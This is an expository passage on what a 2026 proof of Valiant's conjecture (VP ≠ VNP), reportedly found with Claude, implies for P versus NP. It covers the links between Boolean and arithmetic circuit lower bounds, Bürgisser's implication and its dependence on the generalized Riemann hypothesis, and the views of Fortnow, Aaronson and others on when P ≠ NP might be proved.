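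It would be very surprising if the permanent had arithmetic circuits of quasi-polynomial size. If it had such circuits using only constants such as −1, 0 and 1, then Boolean circuits of quasi-polynomial size could count the solutions of NP problems, and so determine whether any exist.

But surprises of a milder kind do happen, such as October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an OpenAI algorithm that solves satisfiability, and even counts the solutions, in time

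2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n)))

for n variables, times a polynomial in the length of the formula. The exponent is smaller than n by a factor that grows without limit, though extremely slowly. Ignoring constants, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2^256. This is still far from quasi-polynomial, where the exponent would be a power of log n.

### Why the theorem does not settle P versus NP

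VNP resembles counting more than deciding, so the Boolean counterpart of the theorem concerns #P, the class of functions that count the solutions of NP problems. According to Fortnow in Computational Complexity, the exact analogue is the statement that polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with depth on the order of (log n)² cannot compute all functions in #P. The depth is limited because VP circuits can be converted to this depth.

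This analogue is weaker than the statement that NP has no polynomial-size circuits, because a circuit that counts solutions also determines whether one exists. Proving the analogue would still be a major result, and the Claude theorem doesn't imply it.

The theorem does not show that P ≠ NP, even though it covers the two-element field. In that field, x·y acts as AND and 1 + x as NOT, so arithmetic circuits can do everything Boolean circuits can, and the theorem proves that the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits there. But a Boolean circuit only has to produce the right values, and over this field different polynomials, such as x² and x, can have the same value on every input. Infinitely many other polynomials agree with the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial on all inputs, and the theorem does not rule out a small circuit for one of them.

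If all these polynomials were hard, polynomial-size Boolean circuits could not even determine whether the number of Hamiltonian cycles in a network is odd or even. That would separate #P from polynomial-size circuits of any depth.

Fortnow's reason for thinking arithmetic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean circuits is that they are easier to analyze. Deciding whether a Boolean circuit is ever true is NP-complete even if the circuit has just two layers, an AND of ORs. The corresponding question for a VP circuit is whether its polynomial is nonzero, and the random test answers it quickly.

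A low-degree polynomial that is nonzero anywhere is nonzero at almost all points when its variables range over enough values, whereas a Boolean circuit can have a single solution among exponentially many inputs. For example, on 0/1 inputs, the product x₁·x₂·…·xₙ is nonzero at only one of 2^n points. But if each variable takes a random whole number from 0 to 100n − 1, the product is 0 with probability at most 1 percent.

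### From Boolean to algebraic lower bounds

An implication is known in the other direction. If some function in #P has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits, then VP and VNP differ, at least for circuits whose only constants are −1, 0 and 1. To see why, suppose the permanent had polynomial-size arithmetic circuits with these constants. A Boolean circuit could then compute the permanents of n × n matrices of 0s and 1s by doing the arithmetic modulo a prime larger than n factorial. For n = 30, a 108-bit prime is enough. Counting the solutions of any NP problem reduces to computing such permanents, so every function in #P would have polynomial-size Boolean circuits.

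In 2000, Bürgisser proved the same implication for circuits with arbitrary complex constants, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that many experts regarded VP ≠ VNP as a prerequisite for P ≠ NP, and the theorem explains why. Strictly speaking, VP ≠ VNP is a prerequisite for the stronger statement that NP has no polynomial-size circuits. P ≠ NP might be true even if such circuits existed, since there might be no efficient way to find them.

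The 2026 proof of the hypothesis doesn't fully remove Bürgisser's assumption. Like Fournier, Perifel and de Verclos, Bürgisser uses the hypothesis to find a small enough prime for replacing the complex constants. But the equations for these constants can have solutions in any number field, an extension of the rational numbers by a root of a polynomial. The distribution of suitable primes depends on the zeros of that field's Dedekind zeta function, a generalization of Riemann's.

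Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof found with Claude and announced by Levent Alpöge on 20 November covers Dirichlet L-functions, which control only some number fields. Nine days later, Axiom Math (2026) extended the method to totally real fields and a related class called CM fields in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*. The field generated by the cube root of 2 belongs to neither class, because x³ = 2 has one real solution and two non-real ones.

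A weaker result may be enough. Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, proved that the zeta function of every number field has no zeros with real part above 1 − 1/6000. The full hypothesis would lower this limit to 1/2. Roughly, the number of suitable primes up to x has a main term of size x and an error of size F·x^σ, where σ is the limit on the real part and F depends on the field. The main term is larger than the error once x exceeds F^(1/(1−σ)), which is F² under the full hypothesis and F^6000 under Thorner's theorem. F is at most exponential in a polynomial of the circuit size, so the prime has polynomially many digits in both cases, though about 3,000 times as many under Thorner's theorem.

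This suggests that Thorner's theorem makes the implication unconditional, though Bürgisser's paper, dated eight days after Thorner's, still states the assumption. Whether the implication needs the assumption no longer matters for Valiant's conjecture, because VP ≠ VNP holds whether or not #P has small Boolean circuits.

### How far away is P ≠ NP?

According to 新智元, the Claude paper's abstract states that P versus NP remains unsolved. Fortnow thinks the theorem offers no way to handle the full power of computation, and calls P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine". Nine days later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow wrote that he expects never to see a proof. A proof of P ≠ NP must rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible neural network, and nobody really understands why neural networks can do what they do.

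A reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do centuries of mathematical research in months, so being sure that AI will fail would require being sure that people would fail for centuries. His example was the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres. Proving it also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and people eventually did so with methods that didn't exist when Kepler posed it.

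The experts quoted by New Scientist hold views closer to Fortnow's. 张 reports that Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford thinks P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods. Tom Gur sees the results as a powerful tool for studying the difficulty of computation, but says researchers still have to find out how widely it applies.

Aaronson's estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP is true fell from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then rose to 96 percent after the new proofs. That rise changes the odds from 19 to 1 to 24 to 1, so Aaronson treats VP ≠ VNP as only mild evidence. Aaronson doesn't guess when a proof might come and considers anything from the next day to a year or more possible.

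Kanade and Fortnow are probably right that the Claude proof can't simply be adapted, since it concerns exact polynomials and P versus NP concerns values on bits. It is harder to judge how long new methods will take. The record for Boolean circuits looks discouraging, since in 2022 the best lower bound for an explicit function of n bits was about 3.1n gates, and a bound useful for P versus NP would have to exceed every power of n. But the record for arithmetic circuits was hardly better before November, and the first substantial improvement was enough to prove Valiant's conjecture.
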